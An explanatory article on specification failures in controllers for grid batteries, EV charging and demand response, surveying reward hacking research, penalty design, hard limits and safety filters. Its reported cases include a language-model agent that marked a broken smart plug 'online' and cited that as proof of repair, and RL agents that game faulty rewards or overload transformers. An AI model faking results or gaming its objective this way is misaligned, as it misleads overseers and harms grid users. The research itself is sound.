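# Specification failures when AI agents control electricity grid flexibility

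## How electricity flexibility is controlled and paid for

Electricity flexibility is the ability to change when equipment uses, stores or supplies electricity in response to the grid's needs. Large batteries have this ability, as do electric cars that can charge at 3 a.m. instead of 7 p.m. and heat pumps in houses that stay warm for an hour without heating. Grids need more flexibility as wind and solar power, whose output depends on the weather, replace power stations that could burn more fuel on request. Prices can change every few minutes, so owners increasingly leave the timing to a controller, which is software that decides how to run the equipment or what to bid in a market.

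The controller needs an objective, and people usually choose a number, such as revenue or a measured cut in demand. This number is a proxy objective, which stands in for what the owner and the household want and what the grid needs. It never fully captures those wants and needs, and the difference causes specification failures.

### Keeping the grid in balance

The wires store almost no electricity, so supply from power stations, solar panels and discharging batteries must equal demand from second to second. Any imbalance changes the frequency of the grid's alternating current, which is normally 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in America. When a large power station suddenly disconnects, the demand it served remains, and the missing energy at first comes from the spinning mass of the remaining generators. This slows them down and lowers the frequency. Too much supply raises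 the frequency. If it strays too far in either direction, protection devices disconnect generators and customers, and those disconnections can cascade into a system-wide blackout, as Schittekatte and Pototschnig (2022) explain in *Distributed energy resources and electricity balancing*.

The grid operator, which keeps supply and demand equal on the high-voltage grid, is responsible for preventing this. It pays for balancing reserves, capacity it can call on to correct a surplus or shortage. In Europe, these act in sequence. Frequency containment reserves respond almost at once and stop the frequency from falling further, but do not restore it. Within a couple of minutes, automatic frequency restoration reserves follow a signal from the grid operator's control system and push the frequency towards 50 Hz, which frees the containment reserves to respond again. Staff can then request manual restoration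 reserves to take over from the automatic ones. After about 15 minutes or more, some operators also bring in slower replacement reserves.

Companies balance most electricity supply and demand through their own planning, and reserves cover only what remains. Schittekatte and Pototschnig cite figures that put balancing energy at about 1–2% of annual consumption in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Every generator, retailer or large consumer, or a firm acting for it, declares a schedule and is financially responsible for departures from it, which gives it a reason to plan. Departures are settled at the imbalance price, usually for each quarter-hour. Ideally, this price reflects what the grid operator spent on correcting them.

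### One day of a 100 MW / 200 MWh battery

A battery of this size can charge or discharge at up to 100 MW and store up to 200 MWh, so at full power it goes from full to empty in two hours. Its state of charge is the energy it holds as a share of those 200 MWh. Suppose the battery is in Europe and starts the day empty. The prices below are invented, and the calculations ignore the energy a real battery loses in charging and discharging.

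Around noon, the day-ahead auction sets a price for each period of the next day. The controller buys 200 MWh for delivery between 12:00 and 14:00, when solar power is plentiful, at €20 per MWh. It sells 200 MWh for 18:00 to 20:00 at €120 per MWh. If nothing else happened, the owner would make €24,000 minus €4,000, or €20,000.

Forecasts of wind and sun change overnight, so traders adjust in the intraday market, where they buy and sell continuously until shortly before delivery. *Rolling intrinsic for battery valuation in day-ahead and intraday markets* (2025) attributes that market's growing importance to these forecast errors. If the wind forecast for the late evening drops, for example, power for 20:00 to 21:00 might now cost €170 per MWh, while power for 18:00 to 19:00 costs €115. The controller buys back the 100 MWh it had sold for the earlier hour and sells 100 MWh for the later one,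 which adds €5,500 before any electricity has moved. A rolling intrinsic strategy repeats this step all day, recalculating the best schedule at current prices and trading the difference. In a comparison by Miskiw, Ludwig and colleagues, even a short-sighted combination of day-ahead and intraday trading lowered risk at similar profit.

At 18:00 the battery is full and has nothing scheduled for an hour. The grid is short of power, and the imbalance price is €400 per MWh. Where the rules allow passive balancing, the controller can deviate from its schedule to reduce the shortage, discharging 25 MWh in a quarter-hour and earning €10,000. But the battery now holds 175 MWh and has sold 200. If the controller buys back the last quarter-hour of its evening sale at €170 per MWh, it pays €4,250 and keeps €5,750 of the extra revenue, bringing the day's total to €31,250. If it waits and falls 25 MWh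 short at 20:45, when the imbalance price is €600 per MWh, it pays €15,000 and ends up €5,000 worse off than if it had not discharged at 18:00.

Discharging a battery has a cost even though it burns no fuel. A megawatt-hour sold at six o'clock cannot be sold at eight, so the cost is the revenue the owner gives up from the later sale. An owner who has committed 20 MW of a 100 MW battery to upward reserve can discharge only 80 MW into the energy market, and must keep enough charge to deliver the reserve.

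Much of the public evidence on battery bidding comes from Australia's National Electricity Market. An auction clears every five minutes, and the most expensive accepted offer sets the price for everyone in the region. A battery's bid has up to ten price bands for discharging and ten for charging, with the band prices fixed by 12:30 pm the day before (Eschenbaum 2026, *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*). After that, the owner can change only how many megawatts are in each band. Each change is called a rebid and needs a brief, specific and verifiable reason. For example, a battery that offers 40 MW at A$150 and 60 MW at A$400 will discharge 40 MW if the auction clears at A$220. The other 60 MW stay unused until the price reaches A$400 or the controller moves them to a lower-priced band.

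### A fleet of home devices

An aggregator is a company that controls many small devices and sells their combined flexibility. For example, suppose 10,000 electric cars plug in at 18:00, and each needs 14 kWh by 07:00 from a 7 kW charger. Each car needs to charge for only two of the thirteen hours. Together they draw up to 70 MW and need 140 MWh, so in theory the fleet is comparable to the battery above, except that it only charges. The aggregator can buy the 140 MWh in cheap hours, or pause charging when the grid operator needs lower demand.

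An aggregator can also sell demand response, where someone pays or instructs users to change their consumption at particular times. The buyer needs to know how much users cut, but meters can't record electricity that wasn't used, so payment is based on a baseline, an estimate of what users would have consumed otherwise. Drivers also unplug early, and some heat pumps are in draughty houses. The aggregator owns none of this equipment and often doesn't own the software. EnergyAustralia's *Updates to the AER’s Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) describes small pooled resources that rely on outside bidding platforms, with accountability spread across owners, operators, buyers of the output and software firms.

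These parties want different things. The grid operator wants steady frequency and some reserve still available at nine in the evening. The market operator, which runs the auctions, needs bids that match what the equipment can do. Owners want revenue and a battery that lasts as long as its warranty assumes. Software providers want to keep their customers, and Centrica Energy's *Why AI-driven optimisation is critical to the bankability of large-scale BESS* calls optimisation performance the key differentiator once trading desks reach scale. A household wants warm rooms, a charged car and a smaller bill. Each of these goals affects the controller's choices only after someone turns it into a price, a term in the objective or a limit.

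### Four kinds of controller

The simplest controllers follow a fixed rule. A thermostat does this, as does a battery controller that charges when the price is below €30 and discharges when it is above €100. Many machines use a slightly more complex formula called PID control, which makes corrections in proportion to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

An optimizer works from forecasts. With pₜ for the expected price in period t, dₜ and cₜ for discharging and charging power, and Δt for the length of the period, it searches for the schedule that maximizes

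Σ pₜ · (dₜ − cₜ) · Δt

while stored energy Sₜ follows Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + (cₜ − dₜ) · Δt and stays between 0 and 200 MWh, and power stays at or below 100 MW. When new forecasts arrive it solves the problem again. Anything absent from those lines, battery wear for instance, counts for exactly nothing.

In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a reward after each, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the expected total reward. The reward can be the same revenue figure. Designers often discourage forbidden actions with penalties, but a large enough profit can outweigh them. A language model agent takes instructions in ordinary words and calls software tools, such as one that reads a meter or sets a charger. It chooses each next step based on the text the tools return.

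*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes PID as still the most widely adopted controller in industry, with rules and model-based optimization as the traditional layer above it in buildings. Most grid batteries use autobidders, software that calculates and submits their market bids. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) defines auto-bidding as an algorithm with a pre-defined set of instructions or rules, and attributes the vast majority of rebids by batteries and renewables to it. In a submission to that regulator, Fluence (2026), an autobidder supplier, explained that its Mosaic system uses machine learning to forecast prices and then optimizes bids within market rules, plant limits and the trader's own settings. Fluence called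 reinforcement learning impractical for bidding because it cannot reliably enforce limits such as a battery's warranty conditions.

Fluence sells the optimizer, so its verdict on the alternative and its claim that a human is behind every bid both deserve some skepticism. It cites the volatile days of June 2025, when many batteries rebid less often than usual and kept to unusually narrow price ranges, as a sign that traders were taking over. Eschenbaum thinks owners rarely override the software because the calculation is too complex and too fast, but he infers this from the difficulty of the task and did not count overrides. Both could be right if traders take over on volatile days but rarely on others.

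Some learning agents are in use. enspired's *Battery optimization*, a 2025 company slide deck, advertises a "self-learning" platform that trades battery flexibility in European markets. The label doesn't specify how much of the trading decision is learned and how much comes from conventional optimization. There is little evidence outside company material. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which includes building control among its cases, found that field applications were rare and that few were adequately documented. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) also reports very few studies on real industrial plants.

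Language model agents are used in grid control rooms, but they don't control equipment. At CAISO, California's grid operator, they review more than 500 requests a night to take equipment out of service. This takes them under eight minutes, and human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro, an executive at the firm that built the system with CAISO, gives this account in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes such agents as being at an early stage of development across power system operations. In an S&P Global survey, 27% of energy and utility respondents reported agentic AI integrated across their organization, but those agents could be handling paperwork rather than controlling batteries. The World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026) describes factories and buildings becoming autonomous energy managers,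 but it relies on equipment makers' statements and doesn't say how many have done so.

The evidence on AI agents in the home is experimental. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) had nine language models manage a house with simulated devices through a power cut, in a total of 810 runs. With the original prompt, the models repaired between 20% (gpt-5-nano) and 96% (deepseek-v4.1-flash) of faults. An automatic rewrite of the prompt left more charge in the electric car, but with qwen3.8-27b the share of critical demand met fell from 84% to 62%.

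### What counts as a specification failure

A specification failure is harm that arises because a controller meets its stated objective and limits, but these leave out something that matters. Suppose an aggregator earns money for cutting demand between 17:00 and 19:00. Its controller switches off a heat pump for those two hours, as its limits allow, and an elderly tenant's flat cools to 15 °C. The forecast is right, the equipment works and nobody lies, but the limits set only a restart time for the heat pump, with no minimum room temperature.

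The flat could also have gone cold for other reasons. If the limits did include a minimum temperature, but the controller's forecast was for a mild evening and it turned icy, the cause is forecast error. Such errors can be expensive on their own. *Balance of Power* found that errors in the Australian market operator's price forecasts could cut a battery's trading revenue by 6% to about 50% if the battery followed them. If a heat pump fails to restart, that is a hardware fault, and if an intruder sends the off command, that is a cyberattack. If a manager invents reductions in empty flats and bills for them, that is fraud. A rough test for specification failure is whether the harm would still occur with perfect forecasts, sound equipment and honest people.

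In one of Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's runs, a smart plug for a television still didn't work after the power returned. The agent, running on gpt-5-mini, sent a message that set the plug's recorded status to "online", then used that status as proof of the repair. It had satisfied only a proxy for a working plug. But its instructions also told it to report what was still broken, so a better-written objective might not have been enough to prevent this.

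The closest official statement of this worry for the whole electricity system is in a staff paper from the AEMC, the commission that makes Australia's electricity market rules. In it, AEMC staff warn that self-learning bidders might maximize profit by pushing the power system to the edges of its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it can run safely. They describe a possible risk and do not report an incident.

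Many of the documented cases involve people, some of whom committed deliberate fraud. Fraud requires a person who intends to deceive, so it is not a specification failure, but it is still evidence about the rule that the person exploited. If a scheme pays for a measured reduction and someone collects by inflating the measurement, the scheme would also reward a controller told to maximize payments for doing the same. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), a consumer group's submission, makes a similar argument about Australian bidding rules. It argues that whether a battery, an AI agent or an algorithm places the bid makes little difference, except to how often illegitimate rebids occur.

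That holds for the incentive, but the chance of finding the loophole depends on the type of controller. A fixed rule does not search for loopholes. An optimizer considers only the actions in its model, so one that can schedule charging but cannot change the baseline will never inflate it. A reinforcement learning agent trained in a simulator can discover a loophole only if the simulator contains it or the agent keeps learning in the live market.

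## Writing the objective and the limits

### What the usual objective leaves out

A battery controller usually maximizes revenue from discharging, minus the cost of charging and the cost of wear. If each megawatt-hour causes wear worth w on its way in or out, the revenue formula becomes

Σ [pₜ · (dₜ − cₜ) − w · (dₜ + cₜ)] · Δt

If w is €10, charging and discharging one MWh costs €20 in wear, so the controller leaves the battery idle until the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds €20. Without the wear term, it would run a full cycle for a gap of €1. For the example battery's day-ahead trades, wear lowers the profit from €20,000 to €16,000.

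Researchers still use this form. *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (2026) trains a controller for neighborhood batteries on the cost of the area's electricity plus a flat charge for all energy in or out, and sets separate budgets for voltage and line violations. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources*, Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou (2025) wrote a similar objective for batteries and buildings that sell flexibility together. It adds payments for discharging and reduced consumption, and subtracts the electricity bill and a fee to the building for each kWh it gives up. They also required each battery to end the day at least half full. Their formula stops at the end of the day and gives leftover energy no value, so without this rule a controller would gain by selling all of it.

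Besides ignoring what happens tomorrow, the formula leaves out the limits of the transformer and cables that connect the battery to the rest of the grid, although it includes the battery's own power limit. It also doesn't hold back charge for promised reserve, so a controller that counts the reserve payment will promise the reserve and then sell the energy needed to provide it. Nor does the formula account for other controllers, which may be reacting to the same price at the same moment.

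Users' comfort is also missing, or present only indirectly. In Mylonas and colleagues' model, a building can give up to half of its net demand at a fee of €0.01 per kWh, subject to a daily cap. The model doesn't include temperature, so a kilowatt-hour from a cold flat costs the same as one from a warm office.

Finally, the formula treats the price as given, although a large battery lowers it by selling. Suppose the price is €120 per MWh before the battery discharges and falls by €1 for every megawatt it adds, the stored energy cost €20 per MWh, and wear is ignored. A controller that overlooks its effect on the price discharges at 100 MW, pushes the price down to €20 and makes no profit. A controller that accounts for it discharges at 50 MW, sells at €70 and makes €2,500 an hour. A more complete objective for the owner can therefore be worse for others, as it is here for customers, who pay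 €70 instead of €20.

### How raising the proxy can lower the true objective

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal account of when this can happen. Write J₁(π) for the expected proxy score of a policy π and J₂(π) for its expected true score. The proxy is hackable if the controller can choose between two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

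Moving from π to π′ improves the proxy but worsens the real outcome. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it never worsens the real outcome.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner gets one clean room instead of two. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though the reward omits the kitchen. The paper's rule of thumb is that omissions are harmless as long as all the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains. A battery objective that counts revenue but omits transformer damage fails this test, since a burnt-out transformer costs far more than one evening's trading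 can earn.

Skalse and colleagues show that when a controller can choose from all policies, including random ones, almost every imperfect proxy is hackable. Suppose the best battery schedule scores 100 on both revenue and true value, and the worst scores 0 on both. A third schedule scores 80 on revenue but overloads a transformer, so its true value is 40. A policy that runs the best schedule with probability 60% and the worst with probability 40% scores 60 on both measures. The third schedule beats this mixture on revenue, 80 to 60, but loses to it on true value, 40 to 60, so revenue is a hackable proxy. A similar mixture exists for any schedule whose two scores differ on this scale. The only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true objective does and those that give every policy the same score.

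This is a demanding standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Failing it shows that a harmful pair of policies exists, but not that training will move an agent from one to the other. The result also depends on which policies are available. If the equipment makes it impossible to overload the transformer, the third schedule is no longer available, so the revenue objective can't favor it.

Whether training does find such policies is an empirical matter, and Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on it. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. None was a power system, but their three types of fault all have battery equivalents:

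- Some rewards gave the right goals the wrong weights, like a wear cost of €1 when the real figure is €10.
- Others replaced a goal with a different measure of it, as when a program pays for a cut relative to an estimated baseline.
- One measured the right thing in too small an area, like a controller that monitors one transformer and pushes the overload onto the next.

Pan and colleagues trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on the true one, while varying the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward fell as the network grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway smoothly, but networks above a certain size learned to stop it on the ramp. This raised the average speed because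 the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck there.

Longer training also led to this result in Riverraid, where it first raised both scores and then lowered the true one. In most cases the proxies correlated strongly with the true reward, so they did not look bad beforehand. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they reported was close to guessing on at least one task.

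The researchers made these rewards faulty on purpose, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. They also chose which reward counted as true. In the glucose task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment, and many patients would prefer the proxy. The suddenness of the failures does carry over to batteries. A controller that behaves well today may stop doing so after an upgrade that only makes it better at its stated task.

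### What newer work adds

Nearly every proxy reward fails a definition based on every possible pair of policies, so later researchers compare the controller with the one it replaces. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on a 2025 definition by Laidlaw and others. That definition starts from a reference policy, such as the rule-based controller a site already uses, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under this policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. The correlation gives no protection in situations that never arise under the reference policy, and a strong optimizer may steer the system into them.

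Liu and colleagues train the controller against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. They prove that its true improvement over the reference policy is at least

r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(D − G²)

where G is the gain in proxy reward, D measures how far the controller's behavior has moved from the reference policy, and both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under that policy. Take r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2. If D is 5, the guaranteed improvement is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. If the controller gets the same gain through much stranger behavior, with D at 13, the bound is 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2, and the new controller may be worse than the old one. Across five environments, this method gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw's, which also penalizes departures from the reference policy. The difficulty in practice is choosing r. Nobody can measure the correlation with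 a true reward that nobody has written down, so a designer has to guess it.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. They distinguish agents that exploited a flawed reward from agents that broke constraints their designers thought were secure. They also argue that large models trained on internet data have not solved either problem and can make both worse.

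Designers often add smaller rewards to speed up learning, and these can create new loopholes. Suppose a designer wants the battery full before the evening and pays a bonus of €5 for each MWh it charges. The controller can then collect bonuses by charging and discharging all day, even when the price is flat. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recounts a 1999 result that gives a safe form for such bonuses. The designer assigns a value φ to each state and pays γφ(s′) − φ(s) for moving from state s to s′, where γ is the discount on future rewards. If φ is €5 per MWh stored and γ = 1, the battery earns €5 for each MWh it charges and gives it back when it discharges, so cycling earns no net bonus. This form leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can't repair a faulty objective.

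A simulation of electric car charging provides an example of a faulty reward in a power system. In *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging*, Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues (2026) modeled 20 public chargers behind a 42 kW transformer that also serves households. The operator buys a power profile a day ahead, and the controller has to follow it. One of the reinforcement learning agents they tested for comparison was rewarded only for following the profile. It scored highest on that reward and charged the cars almost fully, but it overloaded the transformer on 68% of days, by an average of 5.6 kWh a day. Round-Robin, a simple rule that gives cars power in turn and also ignores the transformer, overloaded it less often and by less, on 49% of days and by an average of 1.9 kWh.

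### Putting a price on a breach

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the controller's score for breaking the limit, but this fails if the penalty is too small. Suppose a fleet of batteries can discharge 1,000 kW through a transformer with a limit of 800 kW. The fleet earns a margin of €300 per MWh, and the designer sets a penalty of €50 for each MWh above the limit. In an hour at full power, the excess is 0.2 MWh, which earns €60 and incurs €10 in penalties. A controller that correctly follows its objective will therefore overload the transformer, because doing so adds €50 to its score.

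A penalty of €400 per excess MWh stops the breach when the margin is €300 per MWh, because each excess MWh loses €100. But the penalty works only while the margin stays below €400. On an evening when the margin reaches €1,000, the controller gains €600 per excess MWh and discharges at full power again. Neighboring fleets face the same price, so their controllers have the same incentive to discharge at full power.

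A penalty generally deters a breach only if it exceeds what the breach can earn. For a conventional optimizer, the designer can set the penalty above the highest margin that the market rules allow. This is harder with learning agents, because they find out about a penalty by incurring it. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) describes how a small penalty leaves voltage violations in place, while a very large one makes the agent too cautious and discourages it from exploring.

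Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues measured both effects on their 42 kW transformer. They set one penalty weight in the reward for overload and another for cars that leave without enough charge, then trained a controller at each pair of weights. Each row averages only two or three training runs.

| Price on overload | Price on poor service | Overload (kWh per day) | Energy delivered (kWh per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
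| 10 | 5 | 0.011 | 119.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.051 | 118.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.000 | 109.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.000 | 101.1 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.000 | 92.1 |

Raising the penalty on poor service from 5 to 50 brought the overload back, although the overload penalty had not changed. A penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the other terms in the objective, so a designer who adjusts one weight may undo the effect of another. With the overload penalty at 2,000, drivers received 22% less energy than with it at 10. Most of that loss was unnecessary, since a penalty of 100 had already removed the overload.

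*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) gives the usual reason for using penalties, which is that strict limits on current and voltage leave an untrained agent with few permitted actions to learn from. The paper therefore turns the limits into a second objective and minimizes J_op + κ · J_safe, where J_op is the operating cost, J_safe is the sum of the violations and κ is their weight. This makes training smoother, but it also lets the agent exceed a physical limit when doing so saves enough money.

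Some researchers let the software find the price. After each batch of simulated days, it compares the measured overload with the permitted amount and raises the price in proportion to the excess:

new price = old price + K · (measured overload − permitted overload)

where K sets how fast the price moves. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues used a version of this that also reacts to the latest violation. In full-length training on the small site, it reduced overload from Round-Robin's 1.86 kWh a day to 0.0014. It delivered about the same energy, but its error in following the purchased profile was 22% larger. On a simulated district with 600 chargers, overload fell from 3.59 to 0.0017 kWh a day while energy delivered rose by 16% and tracking error fell by 27%. Self-tuning mainly saves the search for good weights. In the shorter runs, the pair of 10 and 5 in the first row of the table served drivers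 better than the self-tuned controller did.

Raising the penalty for an overload doesn't remove it if the controller is unable to prevent it. In one variant, the agent could change Round-Robin's commands by at most a quarter of their full range. On the small site, the penalty rose to more than six times its usual level, but the overload stayed above 1 kWh a day. The researchers interpret a penalty that keeps climbing like this as a sign that the target can't be met.

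The method that papers often call "constrained" reinforcement learning usually limits an average over many days. A limit of 0.5 kWh of overload a day on average allows 182 kWh on one day of the year if there is none on the others. The same applies to service. In the small simulation, cars left with 98.5% of the expected charge on average, but about 2% of them left with less than 80% of it.

### Hard limits and filters

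A hard constraint removes the trade. In the transformer example, the designer adds a constraint to the optimizer that total discharge must not exceed 800 kW. The optimizer then rejects every schedule that exceeds this limit, whether the margin is €300 or €1,000 per MWh. Respecting the limit for an hour gives up €60 at the first margin and €200 at the second. Because the limit applies during planning, the optimizer can recover some of this loss. If the next hour has room and a margin of €250 per MWh, it moves the 0.2 MWh there and loses only €10 instead of €60.

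Limits on a single device are easy to impose on a learning agent too. In Mylonas and colleagues' design, the agent chooses a number between −1 and 1, and the software multiplies it by the battery's maximum power, so no choice can exceed that maximum. Network limits are harder to impose, because the load on a transformer depends on every device behind it. Sometimes no schedule satisfies them. If household demand alone exceeds the transformer's rating, the transformer stays overloaded even with every charger paused, and an optimizer with a strict limit returns no schedule. Designers therefore often allow a breach when nothing else is possible, with a very large penalty in the objective.

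Another approach leaves the controller alone and puts a filter between it and the equipment. If the controller asks ten batteries for 100 kW each, the filter checks the total against the limit and sends each battery a command for 80 kW. Mylonas and colleagues' version looks for the smallest change that keeps voltages within limits:

minimize ‖a′ − a‖² subject to V_min ≤ f(o, a′) ≤ V_max

Here a is the set of actions the agents propose, a′ is the corrected set, and f predicts voltages from these actions and the agents' observations o. Mylonas and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated network of 33 connection points, five of which had a building with solar panels and a small battery. Over a test week, agents with the filter earned 12% less than the best possible schedule with perfect knowledge of the future, and had no voltage violations. Two sets of agents trained with a voltage penalty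 earned 15% and 16% less than that schedule, with one and three violations. Mylonas and colleagues attribute the filtered agents' higher earnings in this test to faster learning, because these agents never have to learn to avoid penalties for unsafe actions.

One week and five buildings provide little evidence, and the penalty in the comparison looks weak. It was €1 per unit of voltage deviation, on a scale where 1 is normal voltage. A breach of 0.01 therefore cost one cent, while missing the battery's end-of-day target cost €10 per kWh. With a stronger penalty, the other agents might have had no violations either. The filter also relies on its predictions, which were wrong by 0.0014 units on average. These errors are small, but a voltage predicted to be just inside the limit may be just outside it.

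Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues' filter scales down charging when the requested power exceeds the room left on the transformer. It removed all overload from both controllers tested, and reduced the energy delivered by 0.035% for the learned controller and 1.9% for Round-Robin. With the filter, Round-Robin still followed the purchased profile better than the fully trained learned controller did, and delivered about 120 kWh a day against the learned controller's 122. For a small site, a fixed rule with a filter may be good enough. The study measured energy and tracking error but not revenue, so it doesn't show which controller would earn more.

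A filter can lose the fleet money, which these percentages may not show. Suppose the fleet sells 1 MWh for the coming hour and the filter lets through only 0.8. At an imbalance price of €400 per MWh, the fleet pays €80 for the 0.2 MWh shortfall. A controller that accounted for the limit would not have sold that energy, so it makes sense to write the limit into the objective and keep the filter for mistakes. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) similarly recommends soft penalties in training and hard filters in operation, but warns that hard filters need accurate models and tend to be conservative. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of training environments that includes grid batteries, combines both ideas by cutting an out-of-range command back to the limit and penalizing the excess.

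Learning on real equipment still isn't safe without protection. Early in training, Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues' agent overloaded the small transformer more than Round-Robin did, which was harmless in a simulator. A perfect safety score also means little if the test never came near the limit. In *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for power-system learning, nearly every method avoided voltage violations, including the non-learning ones. But voltage never rose above its normal level in these tests, even with twice the solar capacity, so they don't show how the controllers handle high voltage.

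The limit is also a proxy. Heat damages a transformer, and heat depends on the size of the overload, how long it lasts and the weather. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues point out that loading guides allow short, moderate overloads, while their model counts every kilowatt-hour above the rating. A fixed limit of 800 kW can therefore block a harmless ten-minute overload on a cold night, and this extra caution costs the owner money.

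### The Hornsdale battery

A limit or a promise is useful only to the extent that it matches what the equipment can do. Hornsdale Power Reserve, a 100 MW battery in South Australia known as the "Tesla big battery", sold a service to the market operator, AEMO. The battery had to change its output quickly if the grid's frequency moved too far. AEMO pays for this readiness whether or not a disturbance occurs.

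Tesla, which helped to run the battery, updated the battery's firmware at 10:05 am on 23 July 2019. According to CommBar Matters' *HPR penalised $900,000 for contraventions relating to provision of back-up services*, a barristers' account of the judgment, the update changed a setting called droop from 1.7% to 3.7%. Droop determines how strongly a battery responds to a change in frequency, and a higher figure means a weaker response. The new setting cut the response to 1.7/3.7, or 46%, of what it had been. The battery kept offering 41 MW at 49.5 Hz, which it could no longer deliver.

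This had no visible effect for 11 weeks, until the Kogan Creek coal power station in Queensland suddenly disconnected on 9 October. RenewEconomy's *Tesla big battery fined for failing to deliver promised capacity* reported that Hornsdale supplied 13.4 MW instead of the 29 MW AEMO should have received. That is also 46% of the required amount, so the droop setting explains the whole shortfall. No customer lost power. Tesla corrected the setting on 14 November.

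It isn't clear who first noticed the problem. RenewEconomy credits the battery's owner, Neoen, with finding it and reporting it to AEMO. The Australian Energy Regulator said in 2021 that AEMO had told it about the problem after the disturbance. Both accounts could be true if Neoen told AEMO and AEMO told the regulator.

The battery's owner had received A$6.43 million for these services during the period and repaid A$3.38 million. On 28 June 2022, the Federal Court ordered it to pay a A$900,000 penalty and contribute to the Australian Energy Regulator's legal costs. The owner admitted the breaches, which covered 185,738 dispatch instructions, and agreed the penalty with the regulator. CommBar Matters reports that the judge considered the number of breaches and the lack of performance monitoring, but also that the breaches were inadvertent and the owner fixed the fault as soon as it knew.

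This was a configuration fault, caused when a company installed an update that accidentally changed a setting. The battery then followed a fixed formula with the wrong number in it. No software had learned that weak responses paid as well as strong ones, and the correct setting would have prevented the harm. Other companies had similar problems. The Federal Court of Australia (2023) found that AGL Macquarie had failed to comply with 142,522 instructions for a related service between 2018 and 2020, and the Australian Energy Regulator records that CS Energy paid A$200,000 in 2021 for allegedly failing to ensure that it could provide services it had offered.

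The case still shows a gap in the payment rule that a revenue-maximizing controller could exploit. Hornsdale earned its money by offering a response, and only a real disturbance revealed how much it could deliver. Suppose a controller could choose how much to promise, and overpromising brought in the A$3.38 million that Hornsdale later repaid. If caught, the owner would return that sum and pay another A$900,000. Ignoring legal costs and reputation, overpromising would be profitable on average if the chance of detection were below 79%. Nobody at Hornsdale made that calculation, but a controller told to maximize reserve revenue would in effect make it. Testing a battery's response after every firmware update would raise the chance of detecting a shortfall before a power station fails.

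## Measuring a reduction in demand

Hornsdale's weak response came to light because a meter recorded what the battery supplied when a power station failed. Demand response is harder to check, because the payment depends on the baseline, an estimate of consumption that never happened:

payment = price × (baseline − metered use)

Suppose a factory normally uses 10 MW and cuts to 7 MW during a four-hour event that pays $1,000 per MWh. Its baseline is 40 MWh and its meter records 28 MWh, so it receives $12,000 for the 12 MWh difference.

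*Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response* (2017) splits a measured reduction into the user's real response and the error in the baseline. If the factory's baseline is 48 MWh instead of 40, its measured reduction is 20 MWh, of which 12 are real and 8 are error. The formula applies the same price to both. Honest users can also benefit from such errors. For example, a family on vacation receives a payment for its empty house, which would have used just as little electricity without the event.

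### How programs set the baseline

The most common way to estimate a user's baseline is to average their consumption in the same hours of recent days without an event. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020) lists the versions that American grid operators use for weekday events. California's CAISO averages the last ten such days. New York's NYISO averages the highest five of the last ten, and PJM, which serves much of the eastern United States, averages the highest four of the last five. Counting only the highest days raises the baseline, even for honest users. In the paper's simulation of one household, this bias shrank as the average included more of the seven days in the window, and was about zero when it included all of them.

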